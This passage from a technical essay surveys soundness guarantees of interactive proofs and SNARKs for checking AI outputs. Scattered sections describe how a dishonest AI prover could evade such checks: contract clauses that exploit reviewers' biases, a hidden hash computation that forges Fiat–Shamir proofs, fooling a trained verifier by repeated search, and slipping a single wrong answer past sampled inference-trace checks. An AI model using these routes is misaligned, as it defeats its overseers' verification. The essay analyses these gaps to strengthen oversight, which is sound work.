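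Chen and colleagues most often use a condition called *robustness*. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. If a changed answer leads to new questions, the oracle answers those truthfully, and only the direct changes count toward ε. For example, if 80% of the clauses in a contract are fair, changing 1% of the answers doesn't affect the verdict on whether at least 90% are fair, but it may if 89.9% are.

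The computationally sound protocol is the simpler one. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the record. It then uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a record that fits the root and leads to the claimed output. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε random entries, has the prover open them, and asks the oracle the same questions. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the checks all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions. Lowering this probability to 2^−20 would take about 1,400 questions.

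The statistically sound protocols can't use a hash tree. The verifier instead runs an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which it looks at a few entries of a long record and rejects any record that is far from every acceptable one. The prover supplies these entries. The verifier checks the answers in them with the oracle and uses GKR to confirm that the computation would have made the corresponding queries.

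If questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could adjust its record as it answers. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum of each level of questions, computed with an error-correcting code. Two different records that are both close to the right one always have different checksums, so no amount of computing power lets the prover switch between them undetected. However, the checksum grows with the number of wrong answers it must tolerate, while the root of a hash tree stays the same size.

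The table compares the four main theorems. Here *n* is the input length, *D* the circuit depth, *d* the number of levels of questions, and σ a number the verifier chooses. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors, and factors for the security parameter and the question length.

| Computation | Soundness error | Rounds | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions independent of earlier answers | Statistical, 2^−σ | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε |
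| Robust, later questions may depend on earlier answers | Statistical, 2^−σ | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε |
| Robust, either kind | Computational, at most 1/2 per run | Constant | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Computational, negligible | log n | n | 1 |

Statistical soundness requires many more rounds and more computer time. With a million questions, ε = 1% and a depth of 100, the term εℓD alone is a million. But human time is usually scarcer, and there the difference is smaller, because repeating the computational protocol σ times to reach an error of 2^−σ also takes about σ/ε human judgements. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can therefore drop the hardness assumption with few extra human judgements. Otherwise, the number of human judgements rises by a factor of about the number of levels.

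The theorem in the last row needs only one question, but it assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and that the verifier can evaluate it at a random point of a large field. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but its value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy has to process the whole database to answer. People can't answer questions of this kind. The protocol also relies on the short integer solution problem. Its polynomial commitment can use the module-lattice version of that problem, and Anthropic's quantum attack may make people more cautious about that version.

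### Where robustness fails

Many safety questions aren't robust. "Every clause is fair" becomes false if a single clause is unfair, and a dishonest AI needs only one such clause. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't make such a verdict much easier to check. With five people for each of 1,000 clauses, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still reverse the result, so ε would have to be below 0.06%. The computational protocol would then require asking more than 3,300 of the 5,000 questions just to reduce the error to 1/2.

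The honest prover also needs to know the answers. The theorems give it access to the oracle, but if an AI had to consult people about every question, the protocol would save no human work, so the AI would have to predict their answers. Because a single mismatch leads to rejection, an AI that predicts each judgement correctly 99% of the time would pass all 200 checks only about 13% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate a few mismatches, which would require more questions and a new soundness calculation. Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols experimentally, and they leave open which real oversight tasks are robust.

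### What the proof is about

Even a soundness error of zero would guarantee only the exact claim that the verifier checked. Kim's system, for example, checks updates to a hash tree. The claim "some path connects this record to this root" is probably true for almost every record and root, since a path contains many more free values than a root, so even an unconditional proof of it would be nearly worthless. Kim therefore proves a bound for the particular path that the prover sends. The protocol needs no hardness assumption, but to conclude that the root belongs to only one record, Kim still has to assume that nobody can find valid paths for two different records.

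When a proof relies on human judgement, the claim being proved is about what people would answer. If an AI writes a contract whose unfair clauses look fair to most readers, a correct proof will show that those readers approve of it. AISI warns that human biases are strongly correlated between judges and over time, so adding readers won't necessarily help. It lists as an open problem how to stop a debate protocol from using questions that exploit these biases.

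The verifier also needs a complete description of the computation, even if it is too weak to run the computation itself, and the claim being proved would contain any mistake in that description. Nobody can write such a description for some of the tasks that people most want to delegate to AI, such as finding a new research direction. Chen and colleagues name this case as an open problem, and their theorems don't cover it.

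## Security proofs that cover only some adversaries

Most deployed SNARKs use the Fiat–Shamir transformation to remove the need for a live verifier. Their soundness theorems usually cover only provers that use the hash function in a restricted way. For most SNARKs in use, therefore, nobody has proved soundness against every efficient algorithm, and showing that an AI is efficient doesn't show that the theorem covers it.

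### A hash function in place of the verifier

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed the method in 1986 as a way to make digital signatures. Wherever the verifier would send a random challenge, the prover computes

> challenge = H(statement, all messages so far)

and continues as if the verifier had sent it. The finished proof is the list of the prover's messages, and anyone can recompute the challenges and run the verifier's checks. In Kilian's protocol, the prover can't pick convenient positions and then build a tree to suit them, because any change to the tree changes the root, and with it the positions.

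But the prover can try again. If it gets a challenge it can't answer, it can change something in its previous message and hash again, and no verifier notices. How much this helps depends on the protocol. In the forty-round protocol with the taped-over truth tables, a cheating Peggy passes each round with probability 1/2. If a hash function chose each round's challenge separately, she could redo each round until she got the challenge she had prepared for, then move to the next. She would need about 80 hashes to pass a test that she would pass less than once in a trillion attempts against a live Vic.

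Sum-check holds up much better, because a false claim in any round goes undetected only if the challenge is one of a few roots. With polynomials of degree 3 and a field of 2^128 elements, each attempt succeeds with probability at most 3/2^128, so a prover that computes 2^80 hashes has at most about a 2^−46 chance of cheating successfully. Cryptographers say such a protocol has *round-by-round soundness*.

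### The random oracle model

These calculations treat every new hash output as a fresh toss of the verifier's coins. The *random oracle model* makes this assumption precise. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) describes a setting in which all parties share one function, chosen uniformly at random from all functions with the right input and output lengths. They can access it only by sending inputs and receiving outputs. Designers prove a protocol secure in this model, then replace the random function with a real one such as SHA-256, whose short program everyone can read. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern gave the first such proof for Fiat–Shamir signatures in 1996.

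A theorem in this model typically limits how many times the prover queries the function but allows it unlimited computation otherwise. It covers a prover with infinite computing power that makes 2^80 queries, but not a student with a laptop whose attack depends on how SHA-256 mixes its bits, because a random function has no internal workings to exploit. Canetti and colleagues write that a real adversary may gain "some global insight into the structure" of the function. Human cryptanalysts look for such insights, as did the Anthropic model that improved the attacks on Poseidon, and the theorem covers neither when their attacks use the function's code.

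### Counterexamples that nobody would build

Canetti and colleagues proved that no hash function makes this gap harmless for every protocol. In their simplest example, a party holding a secret receives a message *m*, queries the random function at *m*, and reveals the secret if the output equals *f*(*m*), where *f* is some particular hash function. A random function almost never gives that output, so the system is secure in the model. Once the designers replace the random function with *f*, every message reveals the secret.

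Drawing the function from a keyed family defeats this example, because nobody knows in advance which function to build into the protocol. But a different protocol still fails, because the attacker learns the key before attacking. Let f_s be the function with key *s*, and suppose the party reveals its secret to anyone who sends a key *x* for which the shared function's output at *x* equals f_x(x). If the shared function is random, each attempt succeeds with negligible probability, but if it is f_s, the attacker can send *s* and succeed at once. Canetti and colleagues defeat every family with a single protocol by letting the attacker's message describe the function too, and by adding one of Micali's short proofs so that the party can check the description quickly.

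In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Goldwasser and Kalai constructed secure three-message schemes for proving one's identity that the Fiat–Shamir transformation turns into insecure signature schemes, whichever hash function replaces the verifier.

All these protocols contain a deliberate trap. Canetti said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way". Programmers agreed and kept using the transformation.

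### A false proof in a practical protocol

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a protocol designed for practical use. The Ethereum Foundation had asked Rothblum to review a draft bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir with Poseidon, and he was surprised that the foundation's cryptographers didn't know the earlier counterexamples. Their target was a version of GKR in which the prover commits to a secret input *w* and proves that a given program, run on *w*, produces a given output. The company Polyhedra offers such a system, called Expander.

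In this version, the prover gets its first challenge, a point *r*, by hashing the program, the claimed output and the commitment to *w*. The protocol then checks that the polynomial through the claimed outputs and the polynomial through the program's real outputs agree at *r*. This is normally enough in a large field, because two different polynomials agree at very few points. However, the program being proved can also evaluate the hash function.

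A small example modulo 7 shows how a program can exploit this. The prover claims that some secret input makes a program output 3 and 5, which lie on the polynomial 3 + 2X. The claim is false because the program's first output is always 0. If its second output is *b*, its real outputs lie on the polynomial *b*X. The program works out *r* and sets *b* = (3 + 2*r*)/*r*. If *r* is 4, then *b* is 11/4, which equals 1 modulo 7. The real outputs are then 0 and 1, and both polynomials equal 4 at X = 4. The prover now has a true claim to prove and can follow the rest of the protocol honestly. The attack fails only if *r* = 0, which almost never happens in a field of realistic size.

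To compute *r*, the program needs every input to the hash, including a hash of its own code. It can't contain that hash, because inserting it would change the code. The prover therefore supplies the hash as part of *w*. The program computes the commitment to *w*, hashes it with the other inputs as the verifier will, and gets *r*.

The attack doesn't exploit any weakness in the hash function, so a stronger function wouldn't prevent it. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) explains why the usual proof doesn't cover it. The proof introduces the random function only after the protocol and the program are in place, so the program has no access to it. But a real hash function is a short piece of code that anyone can copy into a program.

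The malicious code can also hide in a useful program, such as Quanta Magazine's example of a program that grades homework. The altered version gives every student the same grade as the original, so testing would never reveal a fault. Yet a student with wrong answers can use it to falsely prove that the program output "correct".

### What the attack requires

The attacker has to write or alter the program, so a verifier that accepts proofs about only one program, obtained from a trustworthy source, is safe from this attack. Thaler told Quanta Magazine that programs with the malicious part are unlikely to end up in real applications, because alternatives without it would be more efficient. In the near term, he worries more about coding errors in Fiat–Shamir. Canetti considers the attack "probably a pretty serious" one, since programmers often modify complex code and an attacker could slip something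 in. Yogev believes that someone could use it to steal money. Schneier praises the theory in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security) but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks.

Thaler's reassurance applies to programs that many people have reason to inspect and improve. It is much weaker when an AI writes a program for a task and then proves what the program output. The AI already has the access the attacker needs, and it may be the only party that has studied the code.

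The program must also be able to set its output after it has the challenge. This form of the attack fails if the prover has to commit to every intermediate value and the output before the first challenge, because the program would need the hash of values it hasn't computed yet. But *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the idea to systems in which a program generates the statement. Many modern proof systems turn a program into a long list of equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. If the first challenge depends on the program but not on the equations it generates, a cheating prover can prepare a proof that will pass and have the program generate equations to match. Variants of Spartan and Aurora, two well-known proof systems, are vulnerable to this.

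Interactive GKR isn't affected, because no program can compute a challenge that the verifier hasn't chosen yet.

### Repairs

Khovratovich and his co-authors suggested keeping the program too simple to compute the hash function, and Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on this. Arnon and Yogev consider the approach impractical as a general rule, because hash functions are designed to be simple and proof systems are meant to check large programs. Making the hash function much harder to compute would also make the verifier's work harder, since the verifier has to compute it too.

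Arnon and Yogev instead add a puzzle that takes long to solve but little time to check:

1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle *z*.
2. It solves the puzzle, which takes more steps than the whole program being proved.
3. It hashes the messages together with the solution to get the challenge.

The malicious program is now too small to solve the puzzle itself. The prover can't pass it the solution through *w* either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to *w*. Bitcoin's puzzles wouldn't work here, because a guess solves a puzzle of difficulty ℓ with probability 1/ℓ. Arnon and Yogev make the solver build a hash tree over ℓ/2 leaves, each labelled with *z* and a number, and then open λ leaves at positions that a further hash selects. A solver that has computed at most half the leaves has only about a 2^−λ chance of opening all λ selected leaves.

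The proof that this works covers three-message protocols, in a model where the program being proved can also query the random function. It doesn't cover GKR, which has many more messages and whose verifier relies on a short description of the program. Some contrived attacks also remain possible, such as one on Kilian's protocol with a specially designed collision-resistant hash function.

Fenzi gives a simpler repair for generated statements, in which the prover computes the first challenge from the equations themselves. The system is then provably about as sound as it would be without the program that generates the equations.

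Theorists have also designed hash functions for which they can prove Fiat–Shamir sound without a random oracle. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues did this for sum-check and GKR, assuming that learning with errors takes close to exponential time to solve. Their result covers GKR in its original form, without a secret input. *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) does the same for Micali's construction, using learning with errors and an unusually strong commitment scheme. Its result rules out an attack that works for every choice of components, although some choices are known to be unsound with any hash function. The theorem applies only when the false statement is fixed before the hash function is drawn, so it doesn't give adaptive soundness. Arnon and Yogev describe results of this type as limited in practical use and often inefficient, and say that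 nearly all SNARK-based systems rely on the assumption that the random-oracle proof carries over.

### Groups whose elements have no meaning

SNARKs based on elliptic curves often rely on a second idealisation, the *generic group model*, in which every group element has a random label. An algorithm can give an oracle two labels and receive the label of the combined element. It can also see whether two labels are equal, but it can learn nothing else from the labels.

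In 1997, Victor Shoup proved that such an algorithm needs about √p operations to find a discrete logarithm in a group with a prime number *p* of elements. The proof uses the same fact about roots as sum-check. The algorithm starts with the labels of *g* and g^x and wants to find *x*. Everything it can build has the form g^(ax+b), where it knows *a* and *b*. As long as different expressions ax + b give different labels, it sees only random strings. It learns something useful when two of them coincide, and for any two different expressions this happens for at most one value of *x*. After *m* operations there are about m²/2 pairs, so

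> probability of finding *x* ≤ about m²/(2p).

If *p* is around 2^256, an algorithm that performs 2^100 operations succeeds with probability about 2^−57, and a good chance of success requires around 2^128 operations. Known methods come close to this bound, so no AI can find a much better generic algorithm on an ordinary computer. Shor's quantum algorithm isn't subject to the bound because it applies the group operation to many elements in superposition, which Shoup's model doesn't allow.

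Any faster attack on an ordinary computer has to use the way group elements are written down. Shoup's theorem doesn't limit such attacks, and they can be far faster. In 2019, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues computed a discrete logarithm modulo a prime of 795 bits. A generic algorithm would have needed about 2^397 operations. Their computation took about 3,100 core-years, or fewer than 2^70 processor cycles, because the elements of that group are whole numbers and many whole numbers factor into small primes. Points on an elliptic curve have no obvious equivalent of small primes. Cryptographers therefore assume that attacks on well-chosen curves need about as many operations as the generic bound, but they base this on the attacks they know rather than on a theorem. If Valsorda is right that someone has found a fast attack on 256-bit curves, it has to use the coordinates of the points.

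Jens Groth proved Groth16 sound in the generic group model, so his proof doesn't cover a prover whose attack exploits how group elements are represented. Plonk, another widely used SNARK, often uses KZG commitments. *On the Fiat-Shamir Security of FIOP-based Succinct Arguments* (2025) proves a version of this combination secure, but in the random oracle model, which excludes attacks that exploit the internal structure of the hash function.

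### Assumptions about what the prover knows

A better theorem for SNARKs would be like the one for Kilian's protocol and show that any successful cheat yields a collision or solves some other well-defined problem. Cryptographers call an assumption *falsifiable* if an efficient referee can play a game with the attacker and tell whether the attacker has won. Collision resistance is falsifiable, because the referee can pick a random hash function, receive two different inputs and check whether their hashes match. The hardness of factoring, discrete logarithms and learning with errors is falsifiable too.

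Many SNARKs rely on *knowledge assumptions*. Ivan Damgård proposed an early example in 1991. An algorithm receives two group elements, *g* and h = g^a, but not the number *a*, and has to output a pair (C, D) with D = C^a. It can easily do this by picking a number *c* and computing C = g^c and D = h^c. The assumption is that there is essentially no way to do it without knowing *c*. Formally, for every efficient algorithm that outputs such pairs, there is an efficient *extractor* that receives the same inputs and random choices and outputs *c*.

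For an AI prover, the assumption means that some program could recover *c* from the model's weights and a record of its run. A referee who knows *a* can check that a pair is correct but cannot test whether such a program exists. A model that discovered a new way to make pairs without knowing *c* would falsify the assumption even if it computed no discrete logarithms, and the referee could not distinguish its pairs from those of other provers.

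People have already found such methods for other knowledge assumptions. In 2023, Hoeteck Wee and David Wu described one for a lattice assumption that others had published the year before. In 2024, Thomas Debris-Alazard, Pouria Fallahpour and Damien Stehlé found a quantum algorithm that undermines the assumptions behind several lattice-based SNARKs.

Designers still use knowledge assumptions and idealised models, largely because of a theorem that Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs published in 2011. It concerns short one-message arguments for all of NP with adaptive soundness, which means they stay sound even if the prover chooses its statement after seeing the public parameters. They showed that if a reduction proves such a system sound under a falsifiable assumption, using the cheating prover only as a black box, then the assumption is false, provided that some NP problems are hard enough.

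Their argument starts with a cheating prover of unlimited power, which picks false statements and finds accepting proofs for them that no efficient observer can distinguish from honest proofs of true statements. Such a prover exists because the proofs are so short. The reduction must be able to use this prover to win the referee's game. The argument then replaces the prover with an efficient substitute, which picks true statements together with their certificates and proves them honestly. The reduction and the referee are both efficient, so they can't detect the change, and the reduction still wins. But the reduction and the substitute together form an efficient program that wins the game, which contradicts the assumption that no such program exists.

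*On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* similarly shows that, for many well-studied protocols, no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove that the Fiat–Shamir transformation is sound.

There are ways around Gentry and Wichs's theorem, but each has a limitation. Kilian's protocol needs interaction. Guan and Yogev don't achieve adaptive soundness. The proofs of Jawale and colleagues cover only computations that the verifier could carry out itself, given enough time. For deployed SNARKs, cryptographers usually don't know how to prove that an AI must find a collision to cheat.

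### The practical record

Many cryptographers aren't troubled by this, because protocols with idealised proofs have done well in practice. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argue in *The random oracle model* that there is no evidence that a protocol whose proof needs a random oracle is weaker in the real world. They also describe cases where attempts to avoid random oracles introduced new weaknesses.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed so much about what their result on the random oracle model meant that they printed three separate conclusions. Canetti called the model a bad abstraction, since someone can alter practically any protocol so that it stays secure in the model but has no secure implementation. Goldreich accepted it only as a sanity check that rules out some bad designs. Halevi found it a very useful engineering tool and preferred standards that have a proof in the model to standards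 that don't. But he cautioned against relying too much on a lack of known attacks, because such a proof eliminates many of the attacks that are easiest to find, and any that remain may take longer to appear.

The record is most convincing for signatures. A Fiat–Shamir signature proves one fixed kind of statement, roughly "I know the secret key", so the attacker has no program to hide a copy of the hash function in. In a general-purpose proof system, the prover may supply a program of any size. Such systems have been in wide use for only a few years, and researchers have already produced false proofs in one kind. Koblitz and Menezes wrote ten years before that attack. Their argument supports trust in signatures far more than in zkVMs that run code from strangers.

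Even for zkVMs, an idealised proof is useful because it rules out mistakes such as the forty-round protocol that an attacker can break with 80 hashes. A design without such a proof might contain many of these mistakes. Engineers are also still building on the transformation. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) is a draft of a general specification of it for internet protocols. A shared specification should reduce coding errors, but it can't provide the missing theorem about real hash functions.

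### When the verifier is trained

Idealised models at least cover every prover that follows their rules, however it works, but some proposals for checking AI cover much smaller groups.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies systems in which the prover and the verifier are both neural networks. Its main example is a trusted but weak model deciding whether a stronger model's code matches a plain-language description. Nobody can easily write a formal checker for this, so the verifier learns from examples labelled "correct" or "incorrect".

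Hammond and Adam-Day consider two training goals in place of soundness against every prover. One is to minimise the average error, which can produce a verifier that is usually right on new code but that a prover can still fool with some incorrect code. The other is to minimise the worst error on any input. This is closer to soundness, but during training the worst error can be measured only on the available examples and with the available provers.

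The gap between these goals matters most when the prover can search. A verifier that wrongly accepts one piece of bad code in 10,000 has a very low average error, but a prover that can test its code on a copy of the verifier needs only about 10,000 tries to find a bad piece that passes.

Hammond and Adam-Day describe training as a game and look for rules under which its equilibria, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone, are valid proof systems. They show that this fails for an earlier game in which the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. Even if the verifier chooses its strategy first, an equilibrium of that game need not be a valid proof system, nor a valid proof system an equilibrium. With better rules the two can match, but training a large network finds only approximate equilibria, and a prover trained later may use a strategy that was absent from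 the verifier's training. They cite an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which a verifier became more robust to adversarial attacks over several rounds of training. This result is encouraging, but it is evidence only about the attackers in that experiment. The self-proving models of Amit and colleagues avoid the problem because their verifier is fixed.

### When the cheat is only another model

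A company that sells access to a large language model could save money by secretly running a smaller one. A SNARK could prove that the company ran the right model, but one such system takes around 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

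The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each query, it commits to the *trace*, the list of every neuron's value during the run. The client picks a random output neuron and checks that its value follows from the weights and the values of the neurons that feed into it. The client then picks one of those neurons at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

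Anchuri and colleagues define two levels of security. *Full soundness* covers a prover that may write down any trace it likes. It requires that the client almost never accepts an output that is far from the correct one. *Other-model soundness* is their basic definition, and it doesn't include an adversary in the usual sense. The prover draws another model from some fixed distribution, runs it honestly on the query and submits the resulting trace. For this case they prove that

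> soundness error ≤ ε_sep + ε_tst,

where ε_sep is the chance that two models give very different outputs but similar traces, and ε_tst is the chance that the test misses a large difference between traces. They have to estimate both numbers by experiment. In tests with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the method never failed to detect a model that behaved very differently. They also tried forging traces by gradient descent and other natural strategies, and these failed too.

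A prover that designs its trace for this test could evade it more often. Suppose it changes one neuron's value in a late layer of 4,096 neurons to get the output it wants, then computes everything after that neuron correctly. In a simple, fully connected network, only the changed neuron fails its check, and a random path passes through it about once in 4,096 attempts. The simpler idea that GKR improves on has the same weakness. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated changes to a language model's output can make detection very unlikely, and they leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

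They argue that a modest chance of detection is often enough, because a company that cheats on every query will soon be caught and may face a heavy penalty. If each checked query had a 1 in 4,096 chance of exposing the cheating, the company would be caught after about 4,000 checked queries on average, a small number for a busy service. An AI that wants to pass off a single wrong answer would face that chance of detection only once.

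## Parameters that rest on conjectures

A running system uses one field, one curve or hash function, and a fixed number of checks. Users need to know how likely a cheating prover is to succeed against those exact choices, and an asymptotic theorem doesn't give that probability. Some of the numbers designers rely on come from proofs and others from conjectures, several of which turned out to be false in 2025 and 2026.

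### From a theorem to a number of bits

*Concrete security* replaces "efficient" and "negligible" with numbers. By one common measure, a system has *b* bits of security if every attack that uses *t* operations succeeds with probability at most t/2^b. At 128 bits, an attacker who performs 2^80 operations has at most a 2^−48 chance of success.

A theorem that relies on a hardness assumption guarantees as many bits of security as the assumption provides, minus those the reduction loses. Suppose the reduction turns a prover that runs in *t* operations into a collision finder that runs in 2^30 · *t* operations and succeeds equally often. If the hash function has 128 bits of security, the collision finder succeeds with probability at most 2^30 · *t*/2^128. The same bound applies to the prover, so the theorem guarantees 128 − 30 = 98 bits. Some reductions lose far more. If the reduction needs the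 prover to succeed in two separate runs, a prover with success probability ε yields a solver with success probability of only about ε². A 128-bit assumption then doesn't rule out a prover that uses little computation and succeeds with probability 2^−64, so the theorem guarantees about 64 bits.

The loss may come only from the method of proof, with no attack that exploits it. Many designers therefore ignore it and choose parameters based on how much computation the best known attack needs, which is a weaker guide when the prover may find new attacks.

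Most systems can also fail in several ways, and the total error is at most the sum of the separate errors. If one part has 60 bits of security and the others have 128, the proof gives about 60 bits for the whole system.

### Testing whether data lie close to a code

Hash-based proof systems are the clearest example of parameters that rest on a conjecture. Nearly all those in production use *Reed–Solomon codes*. To encode a message of *k* numbers, the prover treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree less than *k* and writes down its values at *n* points. Modulo 7, the message (3, 2) becomes the polynomial 3 + 2X, and its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5, 0 and 2. The *rate* is ρ = k/n, here 1/2, so the encoded string, or codeword, is twice as long as the message. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree at no more than one point, so their codewords differ in at least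 three of the four positions. Even a small change in the message therefore changes most of the codeword, which helps a verifier that samples only a few positions.

The prover encodes the transcript of its computation in this way and commits to the result with a hash tree. The verifier can't confirm that the string is exactly a codeword, because it would probably miss one altered position in a million. It runs a *proximity test* instead, which should reject any string that differs from every codeword in more than a fraction δ of the positions. The best-known test, FRI, dates from 2018 and repeatedly folds the string in half:

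1. Separate the even and odd powers of the polynomial, so that f(X) = e(X²) + X · o(X²).
2. The verifier sends a random number ζ, and the prover commits to the values of e + ζ · o. This polynomial has about half the degree, and the prover needs only half as many points.
3. Repeat until the polynomial is short enough to send in full.
4. The verifier picks random positions. At each one it opens *f* at *x* and −*x*, which is enough to calculate e(x²) and o(x²), and checks the folded value. It then follows the same position through the later rounds.

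Each position with its chain of checks is one *query*. The test works only if a string that is far from the code stays far after folding, for almost every ζ. A code with this property has a *proximity gap*, meaning that for any two strings *u* and *v*, u + ζv is close to the code either for every ζ or for very few. In 2020, Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that Reed–Solomon codes have proximity gaps for δ up to a certain limit, and designers wanted to use larger values.

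### What one query is worth

A string at distance δ from the code passes a query with probability about 1 − δ, so a query is worth −log2(1 − δ) bits. A larger δ means fewer queries, as long as the proximity gap still holds there. Three values of δ matter:

- **(1 − ρ)/2, the unique-decoding radius.** Within this distance of a string there is at most one codeword.
- **1 − √ρ, the Johnson radius.** There may be several codewords, but the list of them is always short. This is the limit of the 2020 proof.
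- **1 − ρ, called capacity.** Some polynomial of degree less than *k* passes through any *k* points, so every string agrees with some codeword on at least a fraction ρ of its positions. No test can go beyond this.

At rate 1/2, the number of queries needed for 128 bits is as follows.

| Largest δ that designers treat as safe | Value of δ | Chance of passing a query | Bits per query | Queries for 128 bits |
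|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-decoding radius (proved) | 25% | 75% | 0.415 | 309 |
| Johnson radius (proved) | 29.3% | 70.7% | 0.5 | 256 |
| Capacity (most optimistic conjecture) | 50% | 50% | 1 | 128 |

These counts leave out other errors, such as the chance of an unlucky ζ. They also leave out proof of work, a puzzle that some systems make the prover solve before it learns the query positions. The puzzle makes each attempt at cheating require more computation, so it can replace some of the queries.

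A system that makes 128 queries at rate 1/2 may be advertised as having 128 bits of security, but the Johnson radius supports only 64 of them. The other 64 depend on a conjecture about which strings exist, not on how hard any problem is to solve. If the conjecture is true, unlimited computing power does not help a cheating prover against this part of the system. If it is false, a cheating prover has to find a suitable string and fit a false statement to it. AI models have recently become good at this kind of mathematical search.

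Designers can also avoid the conjecture by lowering the rate. At rate 1/4, the Johnson radius is 1 − √(1/4) = 1/2, so each query adds a full bit of security and 128 queries are enough without any conjecture. However, the codeword is twice as long. Mohnblatt (2025) reports in *Proximity Gaps* that most of the prover's work is proportional to 1/ρ, so the prover's running time would roughly double.

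### How the conjecture failed

In November 2025, six papers on these questions appeared within about a week, and three of them disproved the conjecture in its strongest form. One of the three, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), refuted three related conjectures behind FRI and its successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. The counterexamples lie close to capacity and leave open most of the range between there and the Johnson radius.

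In a more encouraging paper from the same week, *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, Goyal and Guruswami (2025) proved that codes with randomly chosen evaluation points do have proximity gaps up to capacity. FRI can't easily use such codes, though, because folding needs both *x* and −*x*, and a random set of points in a large field rarely contains many such pairs. Practical systems instead use highly structured sets, often the powers of a single number. In April 2026, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck) gave a simple counterexample for these sets. It lies below capacity by an amount on the order of 1/log *n*, which shrinks slowly as the code length *n* grows.

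The counterexamples don't immediately let anyone forge a proof. They show that some lines contain more close strings than the conjecture allowed, but a forger would still have to turn such a line into an accepted proof of a false statement. However, the designers could no longer use the conjecture to justify their settings. Mohnblatt calculated that moving to the nearest settings without a known counterexample would increase proof size and verification time by only 2–3%. Moving to settings with a full proof would roughly double both. The prover's running time would hardly change in either case.

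With the small adjustment, there is again no known attack and no proof of security. The Ethereum Foundation, whose blockchain is one of the main users of zkVMs, pushed for the larger adjustment. In December 2025 it set zkVM teams a target of 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year. The transition was still incomplete in August, when the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) noted that deployed systems target 128 bits and that this guarantee "holds in full only if the conjectures do".

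### Proofs and counterexamples found with AI

The foundation is also offering a million-dollar Proximity Prize for settling how far beyond the Johnson radius designers can safely go. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the problems. In August the foundation opened better.codes, a public contest in which people use their own AI agents to work on one specific code. Each entry has to prove a higher number of bits than the last, and the proof checker Lean checks each proof.

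One contestant soon proved that, for a code with 2^18 positions and rate 1/2, the list of nearby codewords stays short up to a distance of 76,790 positions, about ten past the Johnson radius. This would add only about 0.02 bits of security to a proof with 256 queries, but nobody had previously gone meaningfully past the Johnson radius for a specific set of points. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out why the proof succeeded and, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, extended the idea almost to capacity.

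The earlier method, by Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan, finds a nonzero polynomial Q(X, Y) such that Q(X, P(X)) = 0 for every polynomial *P* whose codeword is close to the given string. Factoring Q then reveals every such *P*. A suitable Q must exist if it has more coefficients than conditions, but this counting argument works only up to the Johnson radius. Brakensiek and colleagues let Q depend on several derivatives of *P* as well. The decoder isn't given the derivatives, but a Taylor expansion relates them to the values it is given. That removes enough conditions for a suitable Q to exist at any fixed distance below capacity, over large enough prime fields.

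Within days, *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) used the same approach to prove proximity gaps, and described ChatGPT 5.6 Pro as crucial to the main results. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) later gave a simpler account of both proofs. The theorem is compatible with the counterexamples because it keeps the distance below capacity fixed as *n* grows, while in Krachun and colleagues' construction that distance shrinks.

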